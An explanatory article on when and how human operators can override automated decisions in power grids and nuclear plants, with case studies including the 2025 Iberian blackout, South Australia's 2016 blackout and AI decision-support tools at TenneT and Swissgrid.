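# Human override of automated decisions in power grids and other critical infrastructure

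## What is automated in a power grid, and what does it mean to override it?

A power grid carries electricity from generating plants to customers through a network of lines, transformers and switches. Generation has to match consumption at every moment, and the frequency of the alternating current (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America) drifts as soon as the two differ. Voltages and line loadings also have to stay within limits. People in control rooms monitor all of this, but devices in substations and software in control centres also disconnect faulty equipment, adjust generators and sometimes cut off customers, often without anyone's approval. Telecoms networks, water systems and railways have their own mixtures of automatic equipment and human controllers.

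Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. Within it, an automated decision system is any device or software that selects an action on infrastructure and either carries it out or recommends it, whether it follows fixed rules or a model learned from data. An override is a human act that blocks, stops, replaces or reverses such an action. Both definitions cover decades-old relays as well as neural networks, and the relays are more common in power grids.

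### One lost line

When a branch falls against a high-voltage transmission line and current rushes through it to the ground, the line's protection equipment responds without anyone in the control room taking part. The protection relay at each end of the line responds first. It disconnects equipment automatically when measurements cross a set limit. A common type divides the voltage it measures by the current to get the impedance, which grows with the length of the line, so a low value points to a short circuit nearby. If the value falls inside a zone that engineers set beforehand, the relay signals the circuit breaker to open. On many lines, the breaker closes again after a short pause, because most faults on overhead lines clear by themselves. If the fault is still there, the breaker opens again and stays open.

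The power that the line carried shifts at once onto the parallel lines, in proportions set by their impedances. If planners knew that losing this line at a busy hour would overload its neighbours, they may have installed a remedial action scheme. This is pre-programmed automation that responds to a defined disturbance by tripping generators, reconfiguring the grid or shedding load, which means deliberately disconnecting customers to keep the rest of the grid running. The logic is usually a short rule, such as "if this line opens while carrying more than a certain number of megawatts, trip that generator."

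Say the generator trips. Consumption now exceeds generation and the frequency sags. Governors, the speed controllers on the remaining turbines, let in more steam or water and arrest the fall. A program in the control centre, automatic generation control, then works to bring the frequency back to its target. Every few seconds it calculates the area control error, which in North American practice, leaving aside a small correction for metering, is

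$$ACE = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S)$$

Here $NI_A$ and $NI_S$ are the actual and scheduled net exports to neighbouring areas in megawatts, $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency in hertz, and $B$ is the area's frequency bias, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. A negative result means the area generates too little, and the program raises the output of the plants it controls. This is closed-loop control, in which the system's output goes straight to equipment without a human approving each action. Grids used closed-loop control long before anyone proposed using machine learning in them.

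Meanwhile the energy management system, the control room's main software, has gathered the new measurements. It estimates the state of the whole network and simulates the loss of each further line or generator to find any loss the weakened grid could not withstand. The Dutch grid operator TenneT runs such security studies around the clock, and its new in-house platform ReFlow made the standard ones at least ten times faster, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026). This kind of software calculates from the network's equations and gives the results to people, but does not operate equipment itself.

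Grid operators can receive a thousand alarms an hour. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides by Kroposki from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, describes how an operator responds to alarms. The operator identifies the contingency, recalls a similar case, checks it with a study or simulation, and then redispatches, which means ordering some plants to produce more and others less so that the power flows change. The step of recalling a similar case comes from the psychologist Gary Klein's model of rapid decisions, in which experienced people under pressure match a situation to one they know instead of comparing options.

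### Four ways to override

At which of these points could a person have stepped in, and what would stepping in have meant?

The mildest override is refusing a recommendation. For example, the software proposes to relieve an overload by switching a line to another connection point in a substation, and the operator declines. The grid hasn't changed, so there is nothing to repair. But the overload is still there, and the operator needs either a better remedy or a reason to think the problem isn't real.

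Operators can stop an automated action under way only if the action takes time. A generator ramps up over minutes, a transformer's tap changer (the switch that adjusts its voltage ratio) moves in steps, and a switching plan operates one breaker after another. An operator can halt any of these partway, though doing so may be worse than letting it finish or never starting it. A relay trip can't be stopped this way because the breaker is already open when the alarm reaches the screen.

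An operator can also turn off the automation temporarily and take manual control. Operators suspend automatic generation control and telephone instructions to the plants, disarm a remedial action scheme, or block automatic reclosing before a crew works on a line. Only this kind of override works against very fast automation, because the operator can do it in advance. The operator then takes over the whole task. For example, if a disarmed scheme would have tripped a generator when a line failed, the operator must keep the flow on that line low enough that the generator wouldn't need to be tripped.

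Finally, the operator can undo a completed action by closing the breaker again, reconnecting the customers or bringing the generator back. This is a new action under new conditions, so before closing a line, the operator needs to know that the fault has gone and that the voltages on the two sides of the open breaker match closely enough to connect them.

The usual terms for human oversight fit these acts fairly well. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves, so the person can always refuse, and doing nothing amounts to refusing. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead, so they have to stop it, take over or clean up afterward. Decision support software informs or recommends but cannot operate equipment. The operator still has to carry out the action by other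 means, which leaves a little more time for second thoughts than a system that moves the breaker itself after a click.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grids of the United States, much of Canada and part of Mexico, sorted the uses of AI in system operation into three modes in a November 2024 white paper. In active control, the software operates equipment, and the operator at best supervises it (is "on the loop"). A co-pilot proposes actions that the operator may accept or reject. Decision-making support supplies forecasts, analyses or sorted alarms that the operator uses to make a decision. In practice, the last two modes overlap, since a program that ranks five remedies both informs and proposes. The more important distinction for override is between active control and the two advisory modes, because an operator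 can simply refuse advice, while active control leaves only the harder kinds of override.

### What AI does in control rooms now

Almost all the fast automation in the lost-line example follows rules that engineers wrote, and most AI in control rooms today advises operators. The evidence on AI is patchy and comes mostly from grid operators' own accounts and from papers by researchers who work with them, although New York, for one, has ordered its utilities to report their AI use.

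Forecasting is the least dramatic use of automation in a power grid. ERCOT manages 90% of the electric load in Texas, and its strategic review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools under current uses. One forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw; the other flags anomalies in market prices. The list is short for a company that coordinates about 1,250 generating units and expects AI to transform its operations. Neither tool controls the grid, but a bad forecast can still do harm because people and other programs use it to schedule plants. The operator overrides a forecast by holding more generation in reserve than it calls for.

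Alarm-sorting tools and language-model assistants are mostly still research. Kroposki shows an alarm tool from December 2025 that condenses many alarms into a few findings and follows each with a yes-or-no question. It asks whether to restart the communication link when measurements from several substations stop arriving, rerun the power-flow calculation when lines are overloading, or redispatch generation when frequency is falling. This is a minimal form of human in the loop, since the operator answers all three questions with the same keystroke, although restarting a link or repeating a calculation has little consequence and redispatch changes the output of power plants. The laboratory's other project, eGridGPT, couples a language model to a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, so that the system can test a recommendation before an operator sees it; the slides give a figure of 1,000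 scenarios in 30 minutes. The slides show what such tools could do but are not evidence that any control room relies on them. They also give a practical reason for slow adoption. NERC's critical-infrastructure rules, as Kroposki summarises them, currently allow no cloud services, so the laboratory wants a model that runs on the operator's own premises, on a laptop if necessary.

ERCOT is cautious about language models too. Its review lists limited training data from the field, missing safety guardrails and poor handling of physical principles, and concludes that the models hold promise as supporting tools under expert oversight. Kroposki goes further, envisioning a future control room with more automation "especially in emergency condition", when operators most need help and a mistaken action would be hardest to catch.

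The best-documented AI tool in a working control room is TenneT's GridOptions, which deals with congestion, the overloading of lines and transformers. Operators traditionally relieve congestion through redispatch, which costs money. It is cheaper to change the grid's topology by connecting lines differently inside a substation, so that the power takes another path. There are far too many possible combinations for a person to try. TenneT's paper *GridOptions tool* presents a program that searches them for switching actions that relieve congestion without redispatch costs.

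*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators use the tool, which looks up to 24 hours ahead. An operator chooses the forecast data, sees what would happen under the default plan, picks out the congested hours and checks which elements would overload and by how much. The operator then displays the tool's alternative strategies, compares them, and opens a drawing of the substation to see which switches would move. The tool uses quality-diversity optimisation, which searches for several good solutions that differ from one another, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns only the best one. The operator therefore receives a range of options with evidence for and against each. People make all the decisions and carry them out, with operators giving directions for switching actions by telephone.

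At the time of the study, GridOptions had eight users, all senior operators. It is the example of AI in grid control that comes up most readily, but it is a planning aid for operators with hours to think, and its core is optimisation, which many engineers would not have called AI ten years ago. Viebahn and colleagues measured high usability and moderate trust among these operators, but the tool never offered a less than ideal solution in their tests, so we don't know whether the operators would catch one. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a Delft thesis of October 2025, still placed GridOptions and similar tools in assistance mode, where context and recommendations flow only from the tool to the operator. A review of topology-optimisation software for NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found the algorithms still too slow for planning within the day or a day ahead, particularly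 those that solve the full alternating-current equations, and the interfaces too rudimentary for a control room.

### Learned controllers and the closed loop

Researchers have for years wanted automation that does more than advise, and they have worked most often on voltage control. They usually use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error in a simulator. The network receives a snapshot of the grid, picks new settings for the generators, and gets a score. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical scoring rule. The score is positive if every measured voltage is between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, negative if any is outside that band but all are between 0.8 and 1.2, and there is a heavy penalty for anything worse. After thousands of rounds,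 the network maps a snapshot of a grid with bad voltages directly to a set of corrections.

The case closest to a live grid is in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. Researchers had proposed a platform called Grid Mind, which the abstract of *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations* describes both as a closed-loop control agent and as support for grid operators in making their control actions. These descriptions are hard to reconcile unless "closed-loop" refers to the loop between the agent and its simulator. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* later reported that a software prototype had been installed in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company, where it exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes and computed its control actions in under 20 milliseconds.

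That much is confirmed, but it does not show that the agent's settings reached generators without a person's approval, and the follow-up work suggests a more modest role. In *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) took 10,433 snapshots of the Jiangsu grid from January to March 2020 and tested their agents on 1,000 of them in a simulator. One version of the agent, with no randomness in its choices, repaired 978 in a single step and failed on the other 22. With some randomness, the same agent failed on only 16 but needed about three steps on average. The researchers leave the choice between the two to grid operators' engineering judgement, and describe giving operators "accurate and timely control plans". Random settings, tried up to a thousand times, still failed on 13 of the test cases. Most of the agent's failures were therefore probably snapshots that no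 adjustment of plant voltages could have repaired, and somebody would have had to use another remedy.

The Jiangsu effort probably did not produce a successful autonomous system, judging by one participant's later writing. Di Shi, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, led the 2024 study with engineers from ISO New England, the grid operator for six north-eastern US states. Shi and colleagues write that practical deployment of such controllers "remains nascent". Shi had every reason to mention a success in Jiangsu and would be unlikely to describe deployment this way if there had been one, though a local installation may have kept running without publicity.

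The 2024 results are encouraging, though they come only from simulations. Agents trained on deliberately faulty grid models, with errors of up to 20% in the impedance of every line, still corrected voltages well when the researchers tested them on accurate models. An agent for a simplified model of the New England grid handled ten outages that were absent from its training, and removed the voltage violations in one step across 5,000 test scenarios. When the scoring rule contained no incentive for restraint, one agent used 16 or 17 tap-changer actions in 9,828 of 10,000 test cases. After the researchers added a bonus for each piece of equipment left alone, the agent used ten or fewer in 6,241 cases. Both versions had learned to control voltage. The difference matters for override because approving or undoing 17 simultaneous changes is a different job from reviewing eight, and it came from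 a term in the training score that control-room operators would not see.

Other researchers also report that these methods are far from live use. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard test problems that MIT and other universities built with French, British and German grid operators, starts from the finding that existing learning methods struggle with the complex dynamics and hard physical limits of real grids. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) calls deployment of deep reinforcement learning in real control rooms "virtually non-existent" and gives two reasons: learning by trial and error is too dangerous on live infrastructure, and neural networks lack the physics-based guarantees that grid operators require. That claim is not based on a survey, and the paper introduces a rival method, which creates some incentive to overstate the gap. But the claim agrees with the rest of the field's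 own literature.

The one documented exception to the rule that AI only advises is in Switzerland. The national grid operator, Swissgrid, has to buy control energy (extra generation or reduced output at short notice) whenever production and consumption don't match. Operators used to decide how much to activate and from which offers. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an article on the company's website, reports that an in-house tool called the Optimizer now forecasts the need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them fully automatically. Swissgrid put it into live operation between January and May 2025. This is active control in NERC's sense, with humans on the loop, but the Optimizer only buys control energy and does not open breakers. Steiner doesn't identify the technique it uses, so the Swiss case doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that reinforcement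 learning is absent from control rooms.

The Optimizer began as decision support, and the operators hardly used it. They had been activating control energy for decades and doubted that a machine would do it better, and they didn't have time to consult the tool. The company put interns in the control centre to help raise the usage rate, and eventually turned the tool into an autopilot whose recommendations take effect directly. Operators could override the earlier version by ignoring it. Now they keep an overview and regularly check the results, but only after the energy has been activated. Steiner describes no procedure for stopping the Optimizer or taking the task back, and says one reason for building it was that the job is too complex for people to analyse in real time.

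## How much time does a person have to intervene?

Swissgrid's operators check what the Optimizer has bought only after it has bought it. To intervene sooner, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and then do it, all before the harm becomes irreversible:

$$t_{notice} + t_{diagnose} + t_{decide} + t_{act} < t_{harm}$$

Here $t_{act}$ includes the time the equipment needs to respond. An operator can order a gas plant to start with one phone call, but if the plant takes 90 minutes to start, the action takes 90 minutes. In a cascade, $t_{harm}$ runs out when each failure is causing the next and no available action would stop the cascade, which is usually before most customers lose power.

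Designers can shorten the time a person needs to intervene. Better displays help operators notice a problem sooner, and a procedure written beforehand cuts the time to decide to almost nothing. Designers have less influence over the time available, which depends on the disturbance.

### From milliseconds to hours

Protection relays act within tens of milliseconds, and governors and automatic load shedding act within seconds. Redispatch takes minutes if the plants are already running, because operators have to issue instructions and the plants have to change their output. Restoring a grid after a collapse takes hours.

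For the seconds after a large plant trips, a short calculation shows how little time there is. The generators in conventional power stations are heavy rotors that turn in step with the grid's frequency, and together they store kinetic energy $E$. When one plant trips, customers go on drawing the same power, and the turbines of the other plants go on receiving the same steam or water. The missing power $\Delta P$ has to come out of the rotors, so they slow down. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so at frequency $f$ the rotors hold $E(f/f_0)^2$, where $f_0$ is the normal frequency. The rate at which this store shrinks must equal the missing power. At the first moment, when $f = f_0$, that gives

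$$\frac{2E}{f_0}\,\frac{df}{dt} = -\Delta P$$

and the frequency therefore falls at a rate of

$$\left|\frac{df}{dt}\right| = \frac{f_0 \times \Delta P}{2E}$$

If a 50 Hz grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds (MW·s) of stored energy loses 1,900 MW, the frequency falls at 50 × 1,900 / 400,000, or about 0.24 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it reaches 48.8 Hz in about 5 seconds. With half the stored energy, it takes about 2.5 seconds. Solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and have no rotor turning in step with the grid, so stored energy tends to shrink as they replace conventional plants.

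The formula gives only the initial rate of fall. Governors soon slow the fall, and further trips speed it up. An operator can do little in either 5 seconds or 2.5, so the automation has to respond, and the stored energy determines how fast.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) summarises the panel's findings, which describe the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

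Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing net work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power. Generators can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high.

Operators were intervening for half an hour before the collapse. At 12:03 voltages and power flows began to swing about 0.6 times a second. According to the Spanish grid operator's own report, Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), its control room connected extra 400 kV lines, cut exports to France by 800 MW, and set the direct-current link with France to a constant 1,000 MW. The swings had pulled the average voltage down, so operators also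 disconnected some shunt reactors. The oscillation lasted 4 minutes and 42 seconds. It came back at 12:16, and operators disconnected more reactors. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, in which Iberian generators swung against those in the rest of Europe. Operators connected more lines and cut exports again, to both France and Portugal, and by 12:22 the system was recovering.

People responded within minutes here because the French and Spanish operators had already agreed on a protocol for oscillations. It is less clear whether their measures ended the first oscillation. The panel credits the measures with damping the oscillations. Red Eléctrica does too, but it also traces the 0.6 Hz oscillation to a probable control fault in one solar plant in Badajoz province and says the oscillation stopped once the plant stabilised.

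All of the measures tended to raise the voltage. From 12:22 operators reconnected reactors by hand. They also wanted another conventional plant in the south to help control voltage, and chose a gas plant in Andalusia that needed an hour and a half to start and was due to reach its minimum output at 14:00. At 12:30 voltages were rising but still within Spain's operating limits of 375 to 435 kV.

According to ENTSO-E's slides and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report, the last minute and a half went as follows.

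| Time | Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltages start to climb as large renewable plants begin to reduce output, by about 500 MW in all |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada trips and takes 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | 727 MW of solar generation trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–18 | 77–78 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation trips in several provinces |
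| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

Most of the renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When they reduced output, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Overvoltage protection then disconnected some of them, which stopped them absorbing any reactive power and raised the voltage at neighbouring plants. Many plants tripped earlier than the rules allowed. Red Eléctrica recorded 834 MW disconnecting within 650 milliseconds.

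Load shedding worked as designed and made the voltage problem worse. The Spanish scheme disconnects pumped-storage plants that are drawing power when frequency falls to 49.5 Hz and again at 49.3 Hz, and begins disconnecting other customers at 49 Hz. Disconnecting demand is the right response to a shortage of generation, but it also raises voltage, and high voltage was tripping the generators. An operator who understood this would have had about three seconds to stop the scheme. The only practical way to prevent the load shedding would have been to disarm the scheme beforehand, which would have left the country without its main defence against an ordinary shortage.

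The operators' earlier choices also limited what the automation could do. The direct-current link was still set to a constant 1,000 MW, so it kept exporting to France while Spain ran out of power.

The frequency calculation gives the right order of magnitude for the final seconds. *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) puts the energy stored in Spain's rotating machines that day at 57,097 MW·s. Without help from neighbouring grids, a shortfall of 2,000 MW would then make the frequency fall at about 0.88 Hz per second. According to Red Eléctrica, the actual frequency fell from 48.46 to 47.79 Hz in 1.1 seconds after the lines to France had opened, or about 0.6 Hz per second. More stored energy would have slowed the fall, but according to the panel's simulations it wouldn't have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe, because generators were tripping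 too quickly.

Investigators have found no evidence that AI played a part in the Iberian blackout, though missing records kept them from determining why certain generators disconnected. ENTSO-E's tree of causes consists of plant settings, fixed-power-factor operation, generators that absorbed too little reactive power, manually operated reactors and thin voltage margins. The automation that disconnected plants and customers was conventional protection. Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said that nothing pointed to a cyber-attack, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

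### When could operators still have prevented it?

*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report, places the three big disconnections before the "point of no return". That puts the point at about 12:33:18. Rouco's simulations agree closely, indicating that the grid could lose about 1,268 MW, measured at the Carmona substation, before voltage collapsed. Total losses passed that figure when 550 MW tripped in Seville province, about 21 seconds after the first trip in Granada.

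Nobody could have diagnosed a kind of cascade new to Europe and switched equipment by hand in 21 seconds. Even the 78 seconds starting at 12:32:00 would have been too short. About 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was in service at 12:32, and ENTSO-E attributes the failure to connect the rest to the processing time manual switching needs. The last useful human action therefore had to come before 12:32, most likely in the ten minutes when operators were already reconnecting reactors.

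The operators had time to intervene then, but perhaps not the information they needed. According to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026), they had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were providing. They could see voltages, but these were within limits until very late. The high voltage that caused the blackout did not count as a violation under ENTSO-E's own scheme for classifying incidents, which shows how poorly normal monitoring suited this event. According to the part of the final report reproduced by gruizlegal in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a voltage violation has to last more than 30 seconds, and voltage in Spain was above 1.1 times its nominal value for only 16 seconds.

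Bialek (2026) is less forgiving and argues that the voltage rise "was NOT unexpected". He gives two technical reasons for the slow response. Tap-changing transformers have deliberate delays and dead zones (ranges in which they don't react) so that they don't operate needlessly, and people operate Spain's reactors by hand.

Rouco goes further and blames the operators' own switching. If they had reversed their line and reactor operations from 12:00 to 12:30, he calculates, the margin at Carmona would have been 2,964 MW rather than 1,268. Two generating companies, Endesa and Iberdrola, paid for that analysis, and the generators and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, each have an interest in blaming the other. The operators had also made those changes to damp oscillations, so undoing them all would have risked bringing the oscillations back. Connecting more reactors without switching the lines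 back would have been a safer way to gain margin. The panel's simulations support Rouco's emphasis on margin, since they show that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade.

The panel recommends that grid operators put shunt reactors under automatic control because manual activation was too slow. In effect, Spain's reactors already had a human in the loop, since none of them switched until a person acted. This ensured that a machine wouldn't connect a reactor wrongly, but it also left much of the available equipment unused while the grid collapsed.

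Other grid failures have developed more slowly. On 4 July 2025, a broken wire tripped a 400 kV line in the Czech Republic, and generation in part of the system then fell unexpectedly. Overloads grew a couple of minutes after the line tripped, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). That is enough time for an operator to apply a prepared remedy, but probably not to find one first.

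Operators had far longer to act in the North American blackout of August 2003, when lines in northern Ohio tripped one after another for more than an hour. Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* quotes one of the investigators, Silverstein, as saying that the failure would have stayed "a local Ohio problem" if the utility FirstEnergy had disconnected 1,500 MW of demand. The investigators faulted the company for being unable to monitor its system properly. An hour is plenty of time to act, but only if operators notice the problem.

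### Why nuclear plants don't rely on early operator action

Nuclear engineers have turned the time condition into a design rule. In Britain, *Early initiation of safety systems*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance to its inspectors, says that safety systems should keep a plant within safe limits without needing operator action for roughly the first 30 minutes after instruments indicate that protection is required. Operators may still act during that time, but the safety analysis assumes that they do nothing useful, which engineers describe as giving no credit to the operator.

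The British guidance covers actions that "initiate, moderate or disable" a safety system, so it applies when a person overrides one by turning it off. Suppose an emergency pump starts automatically and will overfill a tank unless someone turns it off after ten minutes. That design fails the test even though the pump started correctly, because its safety depends on a timely human override.

The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 relies on calculated times, although people often associate it with the 30-minute rule. The first version, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set criteria for deciding whether an operator could perform a safety action or an automatic system had to. The next edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), has one interval for diagnosis and another for carrying out the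 action, much like the terms in the inequality above. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate the calculated times and keep track of them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-17* describes how nuclear plants in 1978 relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. In some pressurised-water reactors, operators had to switch the emergency cooling system by hand from injecting stored water to recirculating water after a pipe broke. The deadline depended on the size of the break, so they couldn't know it until they had diagnosed the accident.

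Diagnosis is also the hardest step to predict. Engineers can test how fast a valve closes, but not how long a crew will take to make sense of conflicting instrument readings in an emergency. Acting on a wrong early guess can turn a manageable fault into a serious one. The 1984 standard allowed for this uncertainty with conservative time margins and delays, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric.

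Grid operators have a weaker version of the same idea, the N-1 criterion. They run the grid so that it can lose any single line or generator and stay within its limits, which gives people time to prepare for the next failure. This works only if failures come one at a time. Red Eléctrica's list of what went wrong on 28 April runs to "N-12". The company had a strong incentive to count as many failures as possible, but the grid clearly suffered far more than one. A half-hour rule would also be harder to meet on a grid than in a reactor, because a reactor can shut down and rely on its cooling systems, while shutting down a whole grid is the accident operators are trying to prevent.

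### Approval, veto or a decision in advance

The time a person has to approve an automated action depends on how quickly harm occurs if nobody acts, while the time they have to usefully veto one depends on how quickly a wrong action causes harm. These two times can differ a lot for the same equipment, and together they determine what kind of override is possible.

| Harm if nobody acts | Harm if the action is wrong | What a person can do | Examples |
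|---|---|---|---|
| After tens of minutes or more | At any speed | Approve each action | Next-day switching plans, redispatch for a forecast overload, starting a power plant |
| Within seconds or a few minutes | After several minutes or more | Veto or reverse | Automatic reactor switching, tap-changer steps, buying control energy |
| Within milliseconds or seconds | Within milliseconds or seconds | Decide in advance | Relay trips, load shedding, remedial action schemes |

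TenneT's GridOptions fits the first row easily because it looks up to 24 hours ahead. Approval can also work when there are only minutes to act, if the remedy is ready and the operator only has to recognise the situation, as with the oscillation protocol in Spain. Approval is a poor choice when a missed or late answer is dangerous.

Moving from approval to veto would have helped most on 28 April in the case described in the second row. An operator normally has time to notice and undo an unnecessary reactor connection, which lowers the voltage somewhat, but failing to connect enough reactors contributed to a blackout within 84 seconds. It therefore makes sense to let the equipment act first, without a long wait for objections, provided that someone can stop it from switching repeatedly or when voltage is already low.

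A learned controller needs frequent data as well as fast computation to belong in this row. The Jiangsu prototype received new data only every five minutes, so the whole Iberian collapse would probably have fallen between two updates.

For the third row, people exercise control when they choose the settings, test them and decide whether to arm the scheme. In Spain, control room operators did not control much of that work. Plant owners had set some overvoltage protection below the required limits, and neither Red Eléctrica nor the local distribution companies could see or control most of the rooftop solar systems that disconnected.

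## Why can operators not explain what an automated system did?

After months of work, investigators of the Iberian blackout still couldn't establish why some generators tripped. An operator who doesn't know why a machine acted can't tell whether it will do it again in a minute, or whether undoing the action is safe.

To explain an automated action, an operator must name the measurements the device received and the rule or calculation that turned them into the action. The operator may not know the rule, or the measurements may never have reached the control room. The device may run a neural network, which contains no written reason for its actions. Or several devices may together have produced a result that none would have produced alone. Most well-documented cases involve conventional equipment.

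### Settings the operator did not know about

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia. Five short circuits within 87 seconds made the voltage dip six times. Each dip lasted about a tenth of a second, until protection relays had disconnected the faulty line. Two seconds after the last dip, all 850,000 customers in the state had lost power. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the grid there. Its final report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), traces the blackout to a setting in wind turbines' control software.

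Wind turbines have a ride-through mode for voltage dips, in which the control system suspends normal operation, keeps the turbine connected and helps the voltage recover. The turbines rode through the dips as intended, but the software on many of them also counted the dips. If more than a preset number occurred within two minutes, the turbine disconnected or stopped.

| Wind farms | Limit in two minutes | Dips counted | Output before (MW) | Output seven seconds later (MW) |
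|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clements Gap, Hallett, Hallett Hill, North Brown Hill, The Bluff | 2 | 3 | 226 | 28 |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 6 | 191 | −3 |
| Mt Millar | none | 5 | 67 | 2 |
| Waterloo | 10 | 6 | 97 | 71 |

Mt Millar had no limit, but its turbines cut their output to zero at each dip and recovered slowly. Waterloo's turbines stayed in service. The other nine wind farms in the table lost 456 MW between them.

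AEMO had not known about the wind farms' limits on repeated voltage dips. Owners have to submit computer models of their plants before connecting them, but these models left out the limits, so no simulation could have revealed them. AEMO's own studies concentrated on the most severe single faults, those with the lowest voltage and the longest duration. Engineers rarely test ride-through on a live grid because they would have to cause a short circuit to do it. AEMO also had not heard of repeated dips shutting down wind farms anywhere else.

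The limit protects the drive train and tower from fatigue, and allows time for the resistors to cool after absorbing surplus energy during a dip. But the owners found that they could raise it without harming the turbines, and did so soon after the blackout. AEMO's report, published six months after the event, still listed one wind farm's limit as "yet to be confirmed".

A similar problem had appeared in California six weeks earlier. Solar plants use inverters to convert the panels' direct current to alternating current for the grid. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire caused a short circuit between two conductors of a 500 kV line, which protection equipment cleared in about 42 milliseconds. The grid lost 1,178 MW of solar generation, although the fault had not cut off any solar plant. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes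 about 700 MW of the loss to inverters that calculated a grid frequency below 57 Hz, when the real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.

The error came from how inverters measure frequency. They track the phase of the voltage wave, meaning how far through its cycle it is, and take the rate at which the phase advances as the frequency. A short circuit can make the phase jump. If it jumps back by an angle $\Delta\theta$ (in degrees) while the inverter is measuring over a time $\tau$, the calculated frequency is too low by

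$$\Delta f = \frac{\Delta\theta}{360 \times \tau}$$

If an inverter measures frequency over one cycle of a 60 Hz grid (1/60 of a second), a phase jump of 18 degrees is enough to make it read 57 Hz instead of 60. Inverters filter the signal differently, so the figure is only illustrative, but it shows how a brief distortion can produce the same reading as a collapsing grid.

The affected inverters then tripped within 10 milliseconds. Their manufacturer had set them that way because a table in a NERC reliability standard listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz, which the manufacturer read as a requirement. NERC recommended reviewing the standard to make clear that it allowed a trip but did not require one. A wildfire, a distorted wave and the wording of a standard all contributed to the loss of 700 MW, and an operator looking at a normal frequency display would have had no reason to suspect any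 of these causes.

Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that pause whenever the voltage falls below 90% of normal. About 100 MW tripped on overcurrent protection, and the manufacturers still didn't know why when the report came out.

Once California's grid operator and the local utility knew what to look for, they found more disconnections of the same kind. NERC lists eleven events up to May 2017, the first four on the day of the fire. Solar plants also dropped out after line faults in October 2017 and the following spring, according to NERC's *April May 2018 Solar PV Disturbance Report*. By then, the makers of some inverters still in service had gone out of business, leaving nobody to ask how the devices worked.

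### When the information never arrives

In the North American blackout of August 2003, relays in northern Ohio disconnected power lines that had sagged into trees. The relays' behavior was easy to explain, but the operators at the utility, FirstEnergy, didn't know they had lost any lines.

The US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout found that the company's alarm software had stopped working at 14:14, about 50 minutes before the first of three important 345 kV lines tripped. The operators' screens did not show that it had failed. The operators relied on alarms, and an absence of alarms usually meant that the grid was fine. When neighbouring utilities telephoned about signs of trouble, the operators saw nothing that matched the callers' descriptions. The company's computer staff restarted a failed server but did not check with the control room that the alarms had come back. Engineers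 at General Electric, which supplied the software, later traced the failure to a race condition, a programming error in which two processes use the same data at the same moment and corrupt it.

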